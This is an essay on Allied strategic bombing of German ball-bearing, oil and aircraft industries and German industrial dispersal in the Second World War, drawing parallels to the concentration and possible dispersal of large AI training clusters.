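# Industrial dispersal under Second World War bombing and the dispersal of AI compute

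## Strategic bombing, AI clusters and the comparison between them

Strategic bombing is air attack on an enemy's industry, transport and cities rather than on its forces in the field. Between 1942 and 1945 Britain and the United States bombed Germany on an unprecedented scale, and many of the raids fell on industries that Germany had concentrated in a few places. German officials and manufacturers responded by dispersing production among hundreds of smaller sites so that no single attack could stop it. Aircraft output kept rising until September 1944, but the dispersed factories needed more workers, supervisors and transport than the big plants they replaced.

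Companies now train the most capable AI systems in a small number of very large buildings full of specialised chips. A government that expected an attack on those buildings would face a choice something like Germany's. It could keep the computing concentrated and efficient, or spread it out and accept slower work. Galison writes in *War against the Center* that the American analysts who studied the bombing of Germany repeatedly stressed that air attack worked against centralised production on which many other industries depended, and failed once the Germans had dispersed. In August 1951 the United States made industrial dispersion national policy.

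Whether the lesson applies to AI depends on what must move between the dispersed sites. Germany's dispersed aircraft industry moved wings and engines by rail, and it came to a halt when the railways did. AI chips exchange enormous amounts of data and can tolerate almost no delay.

### The air war over Germany

In 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) tried daylight raids on German factories but gave them up because of the losses. It then attacked oil, aluminium and aircraft plants by night, but its crews could not locate them often enough, so it switched to cities, which they could find. On the night of 30 May 1942 it sent a thousand aircraft against Cologne, and two nights later it sent almost as many against Essen. These dates and figures, like most of those for the campaign, come from the summary report of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), the official American study of what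 the bombing achieved.

The Americans joined the bombing on 17 August 1942, when the Eighth Air Force, their main bomber force in Britain, attacked rail yards at Rouen in northern France. Their commanders preferred attacking specific industries to attacking cities, so crews flew in daylight to see their targets. Even so, only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets during the war fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, which meant that wrecking one factory took many aircraft.

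In January 1943 the Allied leaders met at Casablanca and gave their bombers the task of "destruction and dislocation of the German Military, industrial, and economic system" and of breaking civilian morale. The Combined Bomber Offensive plan of June 1943 put the German aircraft industry and ball bearings at the top of its list of targets. The RAF bombed by night and the Americans by day. In late July and early August the RAF destroyed about a third of the houses in Hamburg and killed tens of thousands of people. The Americans began flying deep into Germany without fighter escort, and stopped after losing 62 of 228 bombers over Schweinfurt on 14 October.

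The bombers went back once they had a fighter that could make the whole trip. The P-51 Mustang arrived in December 1943, and in the last week of February 1944 escorted bombers dropped 3,636 tons on aircraft plants. In that week and the weeks after it, they hit every aircraft plant in Germany known to the Allies. The escort pilots were also now ordered to seek out German fighters instead of staying beside the bombers, and they claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 in each of the first three months of 1944. Germany replaced the aircraft quickly, but it could not replace experienced pilots at that rate, and by spring the Luftwaffe, the German air force, was no longer an effective opponent.

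Through the spring and early summer of 1944, Allied bombers mostly prepared the way for the invasion of France. A first attack on Germany's synthetic oil plants came on 12 May, and the main oil offensive followed the June landings. The tonnage of bombs dropped on Germany rose from 150,700 in all of 1943 to 481,400 in the second half of 1944. By early 1945, steel, fuel and transport were all failing.

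Germany dispersed its aircraft plants mainly in the spring and summer of 1944, just as the bombers were turning to other targets. The transport that linked the new sites broke down some months later. The dispersed plants therefore had a fairly quiet period in which to settle, and there was very little time afterwards to see how they would perform under sustained attack.

### Who ran German aircraft production

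For most of the war, the ministry that ran the rest of German arms production did not control aircraft production. Hermann Göring commanded the Luftwaffe and was also Air Minister. Ernst Udet was in charge of buying aircraft at the Air Ministry until he killed himself in November 1941, when Erhard Milch took over. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942, was responsible mainly for the army. The arrangement broke down over materials, because Speer also controlled much of what aircraft makers needed.

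In the winter of 1943–44, as bombs fell on the aircraft plants, Milch's allocations of raw material shrank, and he proposed to Speer a joint body to increase fighter production. This body, the Fighter Staff (*Jägerstab*), began work at the turn of February and March 1944 and directed the dispersal of the industry. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), Milch was its first chief for only a few days before Karl-Otto Saur displaced him. Saur came from Speer's ministry, had just raised tank output, and was in daily contact with Hitler. By June Speer's ministry was responsible for the entire aircraft programme, and in August the Fighter Staff became an Armament Staff that also covered other major weapons.

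The programme relied on coercion as well as good management. The SS had a place on the staff, forced labourers and concentration-camp prisoners were used on a large scale, and the Gestapo sometimes terrorised people in the factories to raise output. This coercion is part of the reason German industry could move so fast, and a government that wanted to relocate its computing today could not count on it.

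### The Survey and how far to trust it

Most of the figures on German dispersal originally come from the Strategic Bombing Survey, which Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, established on 3 November 1944 on President Roosevelt's instructions. Franklin D'Olier, the head of Prudential Insurance, chaired it, and its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and two men who later became prominent in American foreign policy, Paul Nitze and George Ball. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008), the project's organiser told Nitze he was looking for people who knew nothing about air power.

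The staff of just over a thousand worked close behind the advancing armies, and four of them died. At each bombed plant, a small team assessed the damage, collected production records and questioned the managers. Government papers turned up in barns and caves, in a hen house, and twice in coffins. Interrogations filled gaps in the records. Speer talked for a week or more in May 1945 and told his questioners that his reports to Hitler were in a safe in Munich. *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (Gentile, 2001) quotes Ball, who compared this to finding the page of answers after months spent on a puzzle.

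The Survey's teams could not enter territory that Soviet forces held. Focke-Wulf, the first large aircraft firm to disperse, had moved its work from Bremen to Marienburg, Posen, Cottbus and Sorau, all of which were in that territory in 1945. The Survey therefore had to rely on documents and testimony, without inspections, for some of the earliest dispersal.

The Survey estimated lost production by subtracting what an industry made from what analysts thought it would have made without bombing. The analysts started from German production plans, but the chairman's office warned the field teams that planned output minus actual output would not give the loss from bombing. Firms miss their plans for many reasons. The best-known figure for aircraft is an estimate of this kind: about 18,000 aircraft not built because of bombing between July 1943 and December 1944, against 53,000 that German records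 show as produced. A different assumption about German output without bombing would change the figure.

The production records are also uncertain. German fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, but only a minority of the new fighters ever appeared in combat, and the Survey could not establish what had happened to the rest. It listed inflated German figures as one possible explanation.

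Gentile, a historian and at the time a serving army officer, has a more basic objection. The US Army Air Forces wanted to become an independent service after the war, and in 1944 their officers helped frame the questions the Survey would answer. Gentile argues that the civilians were sincere but adopted the airmen's assumption that bombers should destroy the key industries of an enemy's war economy, and judged everything on that basis. Meilinger (2001), reviewing Gentile's book *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* under the same title, found the charge of bias unproven. He thought it hard to imagine anyone manipulating men like Galbraith, Nitze and Ball, and pointed out that Gentile did not contest the findings.

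Some of the Survey's findings are more reliable than others. It reported that the ball-bearing raids had no measurable effect on essential war production, and that aircraft output was higher in the month after the heaviest attacks than in the month before them. These findings are fairly reliable because they went against the air force's interest in claiming credit. The aircraft report's remark that bombing would have been worthwhile even if it had only forced the industry to disperse calls for more caution, because it presents the factories' survival as a success for the bombing.

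The German witnesses, questioned by their captors after a lost war, had their own reasons to shade the story. The Survey's interrogators complained that every senior man engaged in "buck passing", and they discounted as "alibis" the common excuse that too many models and design changes had held back production. Willy Messerschmitt blamed Göring and Milch for failing to supply workers and materials. Ernst Heinkel believed that Saur had carried dispersal much too far. Both sides therefore had a motive to overstate the production lost to dispersal, since an American analyst could credit the lost aircraft to the bombers and a German manufacturer could blame them on Saur. That is a reason to treat high estimates of the loss with some suspicion.

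Speer and Saur had the opposite interest, and later research has weakened Speer's reputation as the man behind the production boom. In *Demystifying the German "Armament Miracle" During World War II*, Budraß, Scherner and Streb examined the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. They found that the decisive changes came before the war: fixed-price contracts from 1937, and a government decision in 1938 to concentrate on a few types of aircraft. A later article by Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009) adds heavy investment in factories before the war and in its early phase. The Survey likewise judged that the industry had at least twice the plant it needed before the offensive began, and that the surge of 1944 had been in preparation for six to nine months. Output rose after dispersal partly because the capacity already existed, so the rise is poor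 evidence that a dispersed industry runs well.

### Clusters, training runs and checkpoints

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. A training run is the computation that sets the weights, and it often lasts weeks or months. It takes place on a cluster, a large group of AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job.

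In each step of training, the chips run a batch of data, such as text, through the model, compare its predictions with what actually came next, and calculate a small correction to every weight. A large run would take one chip thousands of years, so engineers give many groups of chips a copy of the model each and divide the batch among them. At the end of the step, the groups exchange their corrections, average them and apply the result, so that every copy starts the next step identical. This exchange is called synchronisation. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers also split each copy across the chips in its group, which pass results back and forth many times within a step.

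The next training step cannot begin until the slowest correction has arrived, and chips worth billions of dollars sit idle while they wait. Engineers therefore put the chips close together. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between sites 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least 10 milliseconds, against a few millionths of a second inside one hall. The volume of data is usually a bigger problem than the delay. If a model has a trillion weights and the correction to each weight takes two bytes, one copy of the model has to send two terabytes. This takes 16 seconds over a long-distance line that carries one terabit per second, which is far too long if the computing part of a step takes two or three. Inside a cluster, every chip has its own link of several hundred gigabits per second, so a thousand chips sharing the transfer finish it in a fraction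 of a second. Companies already train across more than one building or campus, which Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes as a growing focus for the industry, but they need far larger lines than this or less frequent synchronisation.

Chips also fail, and in a cluster of 100,000 they fail often. Operators therefore save regular checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model and the running totals that the training method uses, and restart from the last one after a failure. A checkpoint runs to terabytes, which is small enough to send to another city. If a missile destroyed the cluster, the developer would lose the chips and any work done since the last checkpoint stored elsewhere. German aircraft firms had a rough equivalent in their master jigs, the reference frames that several plants used to set their tools so that they all built the same aeroplane. But the firms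 had to ship those frames around the country, and as transport got worse they could not always do it.

The usual measure of a site's size is the electrical power its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, first in November 2026 at about 1.04 gigawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 0.95 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 0.82. The city of San Diego uses about 0.8 gigawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's capacity might therefore be anywhere from 0.74 to 1.45 gigawatts, and the order of the top three is uncertain. A site can also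 run many jobs at once, so a gigawatt of capacity does not imply a gigawatt training run.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.26 gigawatts in 2028, and four other sites are planned to exceed 1.5 gigawatts. Still, these sites have several owners, and New Carlisle accounts for only 37 percent of the combined capacity of the top three. Destroying one site could not remove half of the world's AI computing, which is roughly the share of German ball-bearing production that the Americans hoped to eliminate by bombing one place. A company that depends on one main site is much more exposed.

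## Chokepoints: the attacks on ball bearings and synthetic oil

American planners targeted ball bearings in 1943 because almost every weapon with moving parts needed them and roughly half of Germany's output came from one Bavarian town, Schweinfurt. American bombers hit the town twice that year and cut its output to about a third of its previous level, but bearing shortages did not reduce Germany's production of aircraft or tanks. In 1944 the bombers attacked synthetic oil plants, which were spread across many more sites, and by September Germany was making almost no aviation fuel.

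### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a facility or product whose loss would stop much other production. Most of the supply has to come from a few places, users must have no substitute, and repairs have to be slow enough that stocks run out before they are complete. The attacker also has to be able to return, because bombed factories usually resumed some work within days or weeks, and one raid rarely did more than interrupt them.

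The cushion is the stocks, spare capacity and substitutes that let production continue after a loss. Rostow's *The Beginnings of Air Targeting* credits the word to the Economic Objectives Unit, a small group of American scholars in London, including Rostow, who advised the bomber commanders.

German industry had more slack than the Allies believed. Much of it worked only one shift a day, so a manager who lost some machines could run the others for longer. The Allies could photograph a factory's roof but not its stockrooms or shift rota, and they tended to overestimate what they had destroyed. According to *The Autumn Crisis*, a chapter of the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, British intelligence put German output of single-engine fighters in the second half of 1943 at 645 a month. The true figure was 851.

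### Why the Americans chose bearings

The Economic Objectives Unit began work in September 1942. Its first task was to describe individual German factories for the Eighth Air Force. For each plant, the analysts worked out what every building did, how vulnerable its processes were and how quickly the Germans could restart it. They visited British factories in the same industry and asked the managers which sections mattered most. They also cleaned a pile of German ball bearings and recorded the markings.

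To choose which industry to attack, the unit began early in 1943 to treat each type of weapon as a stock that production adds to and losses reduce. If losses are high relative to the stock, stopping production soon weakens the forces at the front. The analysts estimated that Germany had about 2,000 first-line fighters and lost 650 a month, so without new ones the force would last about three months. By the same calculation, the tanks would last ten months and the army's trucks about fifty.

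In April General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked how long before the invasion of France the bombers would need to start, and the unit applied this arithmetic to ball bearings. Even on optimistic assumptions, Rostow reports, the fighter force would not be halved until five months after all bearing production ended. For tanks it would take nine months. Without replacements, losses would halve the fighters in about a month and a half and the tanks in five months, so both estimates must include a delay of three and a half to four months while the Germans used up stored bearings and finished weapons already on the production line. The analysts therefore knew to expect a long delay. Their estimate also assumed that the bombers would end bearing production completely and that it would not resume.

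The unit compared bearings with synthetic rubber, copper, aluminium, steel, grinding wheels and several other industries, and judged that attacking bearings was the most efficient way to disrupt the whole of German arms production from the air. It set oil and transport aside for the time being because each would have required attacks on hundreds of places, too many for the bomber force of 1943. The British Ministry of Economic Warfare also favoured bearings. Reichert's *Schweinfurt* traces its interest to early in the war, when German bombing of one British bearing plant delayed aircraft production. But Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, refused to take part, and the Americans attacked without him. He called bearings and similar objectives "panacea targets" and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010), claimed that his crews could not find a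 town of Schweinfurt's size at night.

Rostow recalls that the planners of the bearing raids expected Germany to protect fighter production almost whatever happened, especially since raids on the fighter factories would reduce the demand for aircraft bearings. They hoped to hurt the rest of German arms production, though many American airmen assumed that a bearing shortage would ground the German fighters. The fact that tank and gun output held up is therefore stronger evidence against the plan than the fact that aircraft output did.

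Sources disagree on how much of Germany's bearing supply came from Schweinfurt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) says approximately half of German output. The military-history blog Weapons and Warfare gives the most exact figures, 52.2 percent of German production and 39.1 percent of bearings from all sources, but no source for them. Reichert cites estimates from 40 to 55 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's 2010 article says nearly two-thirds, an outlier. A fair summary is that Schweinfurt made about half of domestic output and two-fifths of total supply, which implies that about a quarter of Germany's bearings came from abroad.

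Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt* (2018) says that Sweden provided an average of 57 percent of Germany's bearings from 1937 to 1942. That cannot be true if Schweinfurt alone supplied 39 percent of Germany's bearings and accounted for only half of domestic output. The figure would make more sense as a share of imports.

### The raids of 17 August and 14 October 1943

On 17 August 1943 the Eighth Air Force sent 376 B-17 bombers into southern Germany, 230 to Schweinfurt and 146 to the Messerschmitt aircraft factory at Regensburg. The two forces were to cross the coast minutes apart so that the German fighters could not deal with both. Fog kept the Schweinfurt force on the ground for hours, which gave the fighters time to land, refuel and meet it. About 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt. That force lost 36 bombers and the Regensburg force lost 24. *POINTBLANK*, the chapter on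 these months in the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reverses the two losses, but the Survey and the magazine both give 36 for Schweinfurt.

Eighty high-explosive bombs hit the two main bearing plants. At Kugelfischer, the firm at the centre of the industry, they destroyed or damaged 663 machines. Haywood Hansell, who had been the Eighth's chief planner, later complained that fewer than a third of the bombs weighed 1,000 pounds and that the lighter ones did little. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that in most raids on factories, too, the buildings collapsed but the machine tools inside survived. Workers could often dig a heavy machine out of the rubble and get it running again fairly soon. The Survey's report on the aircraft industry noted that fire did more harm because it ruined the motors and control gear.

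The second raid came 58 days later, on 14 October. The Eighth sent 291 B-17s, of which 228 bombed, and lost 60, or 62 by the Survey's count. This time the crews could see the target and their aim was unusually good, but of the 1,122 high-explosive bombs they dropped, only 143 fell inside the factory area and 88 hit buildings. Oil baths in the works caught fire. Photo interpreters estimated that the raid had destroyed more than half of Germany's capacity to make bearings, and Arnold told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." The actual damage to machines was about 10 percent.

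The best monthly figures come from Kugelfischer's ball department, which produced 140 tons in July, 69 in August and 50 in September. Output did not begin to rise until November. September's output was 36 percent of July's, close to the Survey's figure of 35 percent for Schweinfurt as a whole. According to the 2018 article, production fell to 23 percent of its previous level after the October raid, and Speer later wrote that the town had lost 67 percent of its capacity. These losses are much larger than the damage to machines would suggest. According to the official history, this was because the bombs fell on critical departments, and a factory that cannot make the balls cannot finish the bearings, however many other machines are still working.

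In the four months before the next attack, a commissioner with unlimited power to requisition men and materials rebuilt the plants and began dispersing the industry. The bombers returned in February 1944 and made sixteen raids on the town in all, the last in October 1944. Repairs and new sites restored capacity faster than the raids destroyed it, and by autumn 1944 production was back to its level before August 1943.

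### The shortage test

A shortage begins when the lost output exceeds the cushion. The loss, in months of the country's total use, is the plant's share of supply multiplied by the fraction of its output lost and by the number of months the loss lasts. If a plant supplies 40 percent of use and loses half its output for three months, the loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6 months of total use, which one month of stock would cover.

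The figures for Schweinfurt are close to this example. If the town supplied 39 percent of Germany's bearings and its whole output moved in line with Kugelfischer's ball department, the loss by the end of October 1943 came to about 0.7 months of German use. Speer put stocks at six to eight weeks, or 1.4 to 1.8 months. Germany could have kept using bearings at the same rate, with no extra supply, and still had about half or more of its reserve left.

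German industry found many ways to cope with the shortage of ball bearings. The Germans looked for finished bearings in Sweden and Switzerland. Plants that had not been bombed raised their output, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey called the increase "so great" that it helped keep the situation from becoming critical. Where a machine's design allowed, designers replaced ball bearings with plain slide bearings, or scarce types with common ones. Speer recalled that for a time factories sent men with knapsacks to collect whatever the bearing plants had made that day.

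That last detail suggests that the stocks were uneven. The test treats bearings as interchangeable, but they were not. A typical aircraft engine used more than 1,000, and a factory with a month's supply of most sizes but none of one could not finish an engine. Some factories could therefore run short well before the national stock ran out. The men with knapsacks are a sign that this was beginning to happen in the autumn of 1943, but the shortages did not last long enough or spread far enough to show in weapons output.

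A raid from earlier that summer gives an independent check on the method. On 22 June 1943, 183 American bombers attacked the synthetic rubber plant at Hüls in the Ruhr, which had about 30 percent of Germany's capacity. The plant shut for a month and took about six more to recover fully. It lost 12,000 tons, which was about three months of its normal output and 0.9 months of national production. Germany's rubber reserve fell to about a month and a half. A second raid as effective as the first would have cut the reserve to about half a month, and a third would have used it up. The Survey, using a different method, similarly thought three to five strong attacks would have put Hüls out of action. The Allies made no further major attack on the plant, which amazed the Germans, and in March 1944 it reached its highest output of the war.

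### Would more raids on Schweinfurt have worked?

Speer and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey agree about what happened after the Schweinfurt raids, although people often quote him against the Survey. The Survey used the records of the bearing makers and their customers and found no measurable effect. Speer wrote that "not a tank, plane, or other piece of weaponry" had gone unbuilt for lack of bearings. But he criticized the Allies for stopping, saying they "threw away success when it was already in their hands." After the first raid, he had warned that arms production would suffer within four months if the attacks continued. According to Weapons and Warfare, he warned that it would come to a standstill.

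The Survey took a similar view. It thought Germany's bearing supply might have become critical if the Americans had followed up the two raids of 1943. Galbraith, the Survey director in charge of its work on the overall effects of the bombing, was harsher, writing long afterwards in Outlook India that the attacks on ball-bearing plants were "sadly useless".

The shortage test partly supports Speer. If later raids had held Schweinfurt at 23 percent of its old output, Germany's stock of bearings would have shrunk by about 0.3 months of use every month. What was left of Speer's six to eight weeks of stock would then have run out between early January and late February 1944, a little later than the four months he allowed. American bombers did not return until late February, and the plants had been recovering since November.

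However, running out of stock would not have stopped German production. About 70 percent of the normal supply would still have been arriving, and Speer's ministry could have taken bearings from trucks and civilian machinery before it touched fighters and tanks. Substitution would also have helped. The shortage would have been serious if particular sizes had run out and designers could not do without them, but nobody can now say how likely that was. "Critical" seems a reasonable word for the shortage, but "standstill" seems too strong. Speer's testimony also needs some discounting, because his recovery looked better the closer Germany had come to disaster.

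The Americans could not easily have gone back to Schweinfurt. The Eighth Air Force lost 148 bombers in six days that October, and in September it had on average only 373 bombers and crews fit for combat. No fighter could yet escort the bombers to Schweinfurt and back. At the loss rate of the October raid, a crew could expect to survive about five missions of a 25-mission tour. The RAF might have attacked at night, but Harris had refused.

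The commanders were also slow to see that they needed to return. The first version of the plan for the next big offensive, drawn up at the start of November, left out Schweinfurt. On 18 November the British Ministry of Home Security reported that the bearing plants were ready for "practically immediate re-attack". The Economic Objectives Unit had insisted since January 1943 that bombers must attack a chosen industry persistently and keep it crippled, but in 1943 the Eighth Air Force was not strong enough to do that to any target deep in Germany.

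### Synthetic oil

Germany had little crude oil and made most of its fuel from coal in very large chemical works. Earlier bombing of oil targets had produced poor results. In August 1943 American crews suffered heavy losses in a low-level raid on the refineries at Ploesti in Romania, Germany's main source of crude-oil products. Deliveries from there kept rising until the attacks resumed in April 1944.

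By the end of February 1944 the planners thought the bomber force was big enough to attack oil. The Economic Objectives Unit counted 23 synthetic plants and 31 refineries that made over 90 percent of the Axis countries' refined and synthetic oil. Bearings came from only a handful of plants, so oil was the worse target by the test of concentration. But aviation gasoline production was much more concentrated than oil production as a whole. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that 13 synthetic plants and, to a small extent, three more that opened in 1944 supplied all of it. In its draft plan, the Economic Objectives Unit estimated that stocks of finished oil products would last only a few months of military operations. General Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, preferred to bomb French railways first, which delayed the oil offensive by about two months.

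The first attack came on 12 May 1944. The synthetic plants had been making about 310,000 tons of oil products a month. This fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. No substitute existed. From May onwards the Germans used more oil than they made, and their stocks were almost gone within six months.

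The fall was not due to slow repair. At Leuna, the largest of the synthetic plants, the Germans repaired the damage about as quickly as anyone could have hoped:

| Attack on Leuna (1944) | What followed |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Partly running again after about 10 days |
| 28 May | Restarted on 3 June, at 75 percent of capacity by early July |
| 7 July | Restarted after 2 days, at 53 percent by 19 July |
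| 20 July | Restarted after 3 days, at 35 percent by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five attacks up to 7 October | Closed until 14 October |
| Small raid on 2 November | At 28 percent by 20 November |

Each time Leuna recovered, it reached a lower level of output than before, and bombers attacked again before it returned to full capacity. From the first attack to the end of the war, it ran at an average of 9 percent of capacity. This took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, about 50 percent more than the roughly 12,000 tons dropped on the bearing plants at Schweinfurt. Crews considered Leuna the most dangerous target in Germany because of its heavy flak and effective smoke screen, and their bombing was inaccurate. They compensated by returning often, and the longest gap between attacks from May to October was 40 days, compared with four months at Schweinfurt.

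They could return because the German fighter force had ceased to be effective in the spring, and the oil attacks then helped to keep it weak. To save fuel, the Luftwaffe cut pilot training further, and in August manufacturers reduced the final running-in of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. The unit had calculated that a loss of bearings would take months to affect the front, but a loss of fuel affected it much sooner because an air force burns fuel every day.

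Hitler's government responded to the oil attacks, as it had to the attacks on bearings, by appointing a commissioner. Edmund Geilenberg was given first call on men and materials, and used as many as 350,000 men to repair the bombed plants, build new ones underground and disperse production among smaller sites. According to the Survey, the repair workers had a saying that as soon as they finished, "tomorrow the bombers will come again." The programme had little time, as Speer's letters to Hitler that summer show. On 30 June he wrote that by 22 June the attacks had raised losses of aviation gasoline to as much as 90 percent.

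Without Geilenberg's repair gangs, Leuna and the other plants would have stayed shut after the first few raids. The dispersal programme achieved much less, because a synthetic oil plant was so large and complicated that Geilenberg's staff could not easily split it between sites. The dispersed and underground plants were still unfinished when the war ended.

Oil also shows how many other industries can depend on one. The synthetic plants made most of Germany's nitrogen, which goes into both explosives and fertiliser, and two of them accounted for 60 percent of it. Nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. Farmers had received 54 percent of the supply in the 1943–44 crop year. To keep the munitions factories working, the government first planned to give them 25 percent the next year and then nothing. By the end of 1944 there was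 little left to take from agriculture, and the factories began to fill shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant, at Schkopau, stopped because it needed hydrogen from Leuna. The plant at Hüls, which had recovered completely from the raid of 1943, lost much of its output in the summer of 1944 when the Ruhr oil plants that supplied its gas stopped producing.

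The army felt the shortage by the end of the year. When Germany attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December, its fuel reserves were too small for the operation, and the commanders were counting on capturing Allied stocks. Many armoured units ran out of petrol and lost their tanks. In February and March 1945 the Germans assembled 1,200 tanks against the Soviet bridgehead at Baranov on the Vistula, but the tanks were stranded without fuel and Soviet forces overran them.

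Factories building airframes, the bodies and wings of aircraft, contained few specialised installations. Rostow's unit had noticed this in 1943 and predicted that bomb damage to the factories would not last long. The lack of specialised installations also meant that the Germans could move an airframe factory into sheds, tunnels and woods far more easily than they could move an oil plant.

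## Dispersal: how the German aircraft industry was broken up

In 1944 German aircraft firms moved much of their work out of 27 large airframe plants and about 51 engine plants into about 550 smaller sites. Monthly output doubled between February and July, while the move was under way. The Air Ministry had planned the dispersal in 1942, but it gave the general order only at the end of February 1944, after American bombers had damaged most of the main plants.

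### What dispersal is

Dispersal means splitting production among many sites so that no single attack stops it. Its mildest form is to space out the buildings of one plant. In the 1930s the German Air Ministry limited most new aircraft-factory buildings to about 75,000 square feet, so a typical plant had several buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. According to Gilbert, in *The Air Offensive Against Germany*, the plants usually had two production centres for each part in case a bomb hit one. Spacing limits the damage from a fire or a few bombs. It does much less against a raid that covers the whole site. In February 1944 American bombers damaged nearly every building at Messerschmitt's two Regensburg factories.

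A firm can also move its work beyond the range of the bombers. British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941 persuaded Kurt Tank, the head of Focke-Wulf, to do this, and late in 1941 the firm decided to move production to four towns further east. Distance protected the new plants for less than two years. On 9 October 1943 the Americans flew their longest raid so far and wrecked the factory at Marienburg in East Prussia, and by mid-April 1944 they had bombed all four towns.

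The most thorough form of dispersal, which the Germans adopted in 1944, splits the work itself among many places. One site makes wings, another tail sections and another fuselages, and trains carry them to the final assembly site. At some aircraft firms, these steps were several hundred miles apart.

Splitting production among several sites without duplicating it can make it less reliable. Suppose an aircraft needs ten main parts, one site makes each, and every site has a 10 percent chance of being out of action in any month. All ten parts will be available only 35 percent of the time, while a single big factory with the same risk would be working 90 percent of the time. If two sites make each part, and either can meet the whole demand, all ten parts will be available 90 percent of the time. Dispersal does better than the big factory when each site is at lower risk, and a small workshop is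 harder to find and less worth bombing. With a risk of 2 percent per site, the paired system would have every part available more than 99 percent of the time.

The German plan of 1944 therefore called for several sources of every part, and even of final assembly. Firms that relied on a single source were vulnerable. In May 1944 bombers knocked out the Posen plant, Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies for the FW 190 fighter. The committee that coordinated FW 190 production supplied tail assemblies from the reserves of Arado and Fieseler, which also built the aircraft, while Focke-Wulf set up new sites to make them.

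A firm can harden or conceal a factory without dispersing it. Hardening protects the site with blast walls or concrete, or by putting it underground, even if the enemy knows where it is, while concealment keeps the enemy from finding it. Dispersal makes concealment easier, because a converted textile mill looks much less like an aircraft factory than a group of hangars does.

### The delayed decision

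The industry was fairly well placed at the start of the war because no one region dominated it and the plants built after 1934 stood in open country outside the towns. In April 1942, after a British attack, the Air Ministry told aircraft firms to move their stores of materials into neighbouring towns. That summer it completed a study of how to disperse the whole industry, but nobody acted on it.

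According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the High Command disliked such a plainly defensive proposal, and industrialists objected that dispersed production would be inefficient and costly. The industrialists were right about the cost, which would have been immediate, while few people in authority expected the raids that dispersal would protect against. Göring had promised that no enemy bombs would fall on the Reich. Messerschmitt believed until 1943 that bombers based in Britain could not reach his main plants at Augsburg and Regensburg, and many Germans thought the Americans would not dare to fly so far in daylight.

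According to Gilbert, Göring called a meeting in Berlin on the morning after the second Schweinfurt raid in October 1943 and demanded to know why the ball-bearing industry had not dispersed. He calmed down when someone reminded him of his promise. The bearing firms began to move at once. By February 1944 VKF, one of the Schweinfurt companies, had moved 549 machines elsewhere, 27 percent of its stock. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* judges that the town was by then only about 60 percent as valuable a target as it had been in October.

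Aircraft firms were also moving without waiting for a general order. After the August 1943 raid on Regensburg, Messerschmitt began to spread its work among small factories in the surrounding district. That raid kept the Regensburg plants below schedule for five months, and a much heavier attack in February 1944 kept them below schedule for four. This is some evidence that the early moves helped, although the firm had also gained practice in making repairs.

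Witnesses disagree about when dispersal began. In a 1945 report reproduced by the military-history website EUCMH (2022), a German witness says that the industry began dispersing its fighter factories in earnest early in 1943. That seems too early, because most firms had little reason to move before the raids began to affect production. Milch said at his Nuremberg trial that this happened towards the middle of 1943, when the heavy American daylight attacks started (transcript published by Harvard Law School). The witness in the 1945 report may have been thinking of a company like Focke-Wulf, which had already moved. The official history describes the moves in the second half of 1943 as local and unsystematic, which fits the other evidence better.

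About eighteen months passed between the Air Ministry's study and the general order. For most of that time the factories were working a single shift, and the firms could have fitted out second sites with fairly little disruption. By the time they had to disperse, they were also trying to double production.

### The raids of February 1944

On 20 February 1944 the Eighth Air Force sent more than 1,000 bombers against twelve aircraft factories, escorted by 17 American fighter groups and 16 RAF squadrons. It lost 21 bombers, compared with 60 out of 651 on 11 January, when it had attacked many of the same places. The raids continued on 21, 22, 24 and 25 February, and the Fifteenth Air Force, based in Italy, joined from the 22nd. Publicists and the press called the campaign the Big Week. The Americans dropped almost 10,000 tons of bombs on targets of all kinds, about as much as the Eighth had dropped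 in its first year, and lost 226 bombers, about 6 percent of those that attacked.

Bad weather disrupted much of the plan. On 22 February only 99 of the 466 bombers the Eighth sent hit their main targets. Even so, the week's bombing destroyed or damaged 75 percent of the buildings in plants that made 90 percent of Germany's aircraft. At Regensburg, output fell from 435 aircraft in January to 135 in March. The Gotha works lost six or seven weeks' production, equivalent to 140 aircraft, and took just over two months to return to full capacity. Augsburg lost about a third of its capacity and recovered in just over a month.

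At the Leipzig plants of Erla, which built about a third of all Me 109 fighters, the bombing on 20 February killed some 450 workers in slit trenches and poor shelters and destroyed about forty finished aircraft. After this raid, the management decided to disperse production in earnest. The general order for the industry to disperse followed within days.

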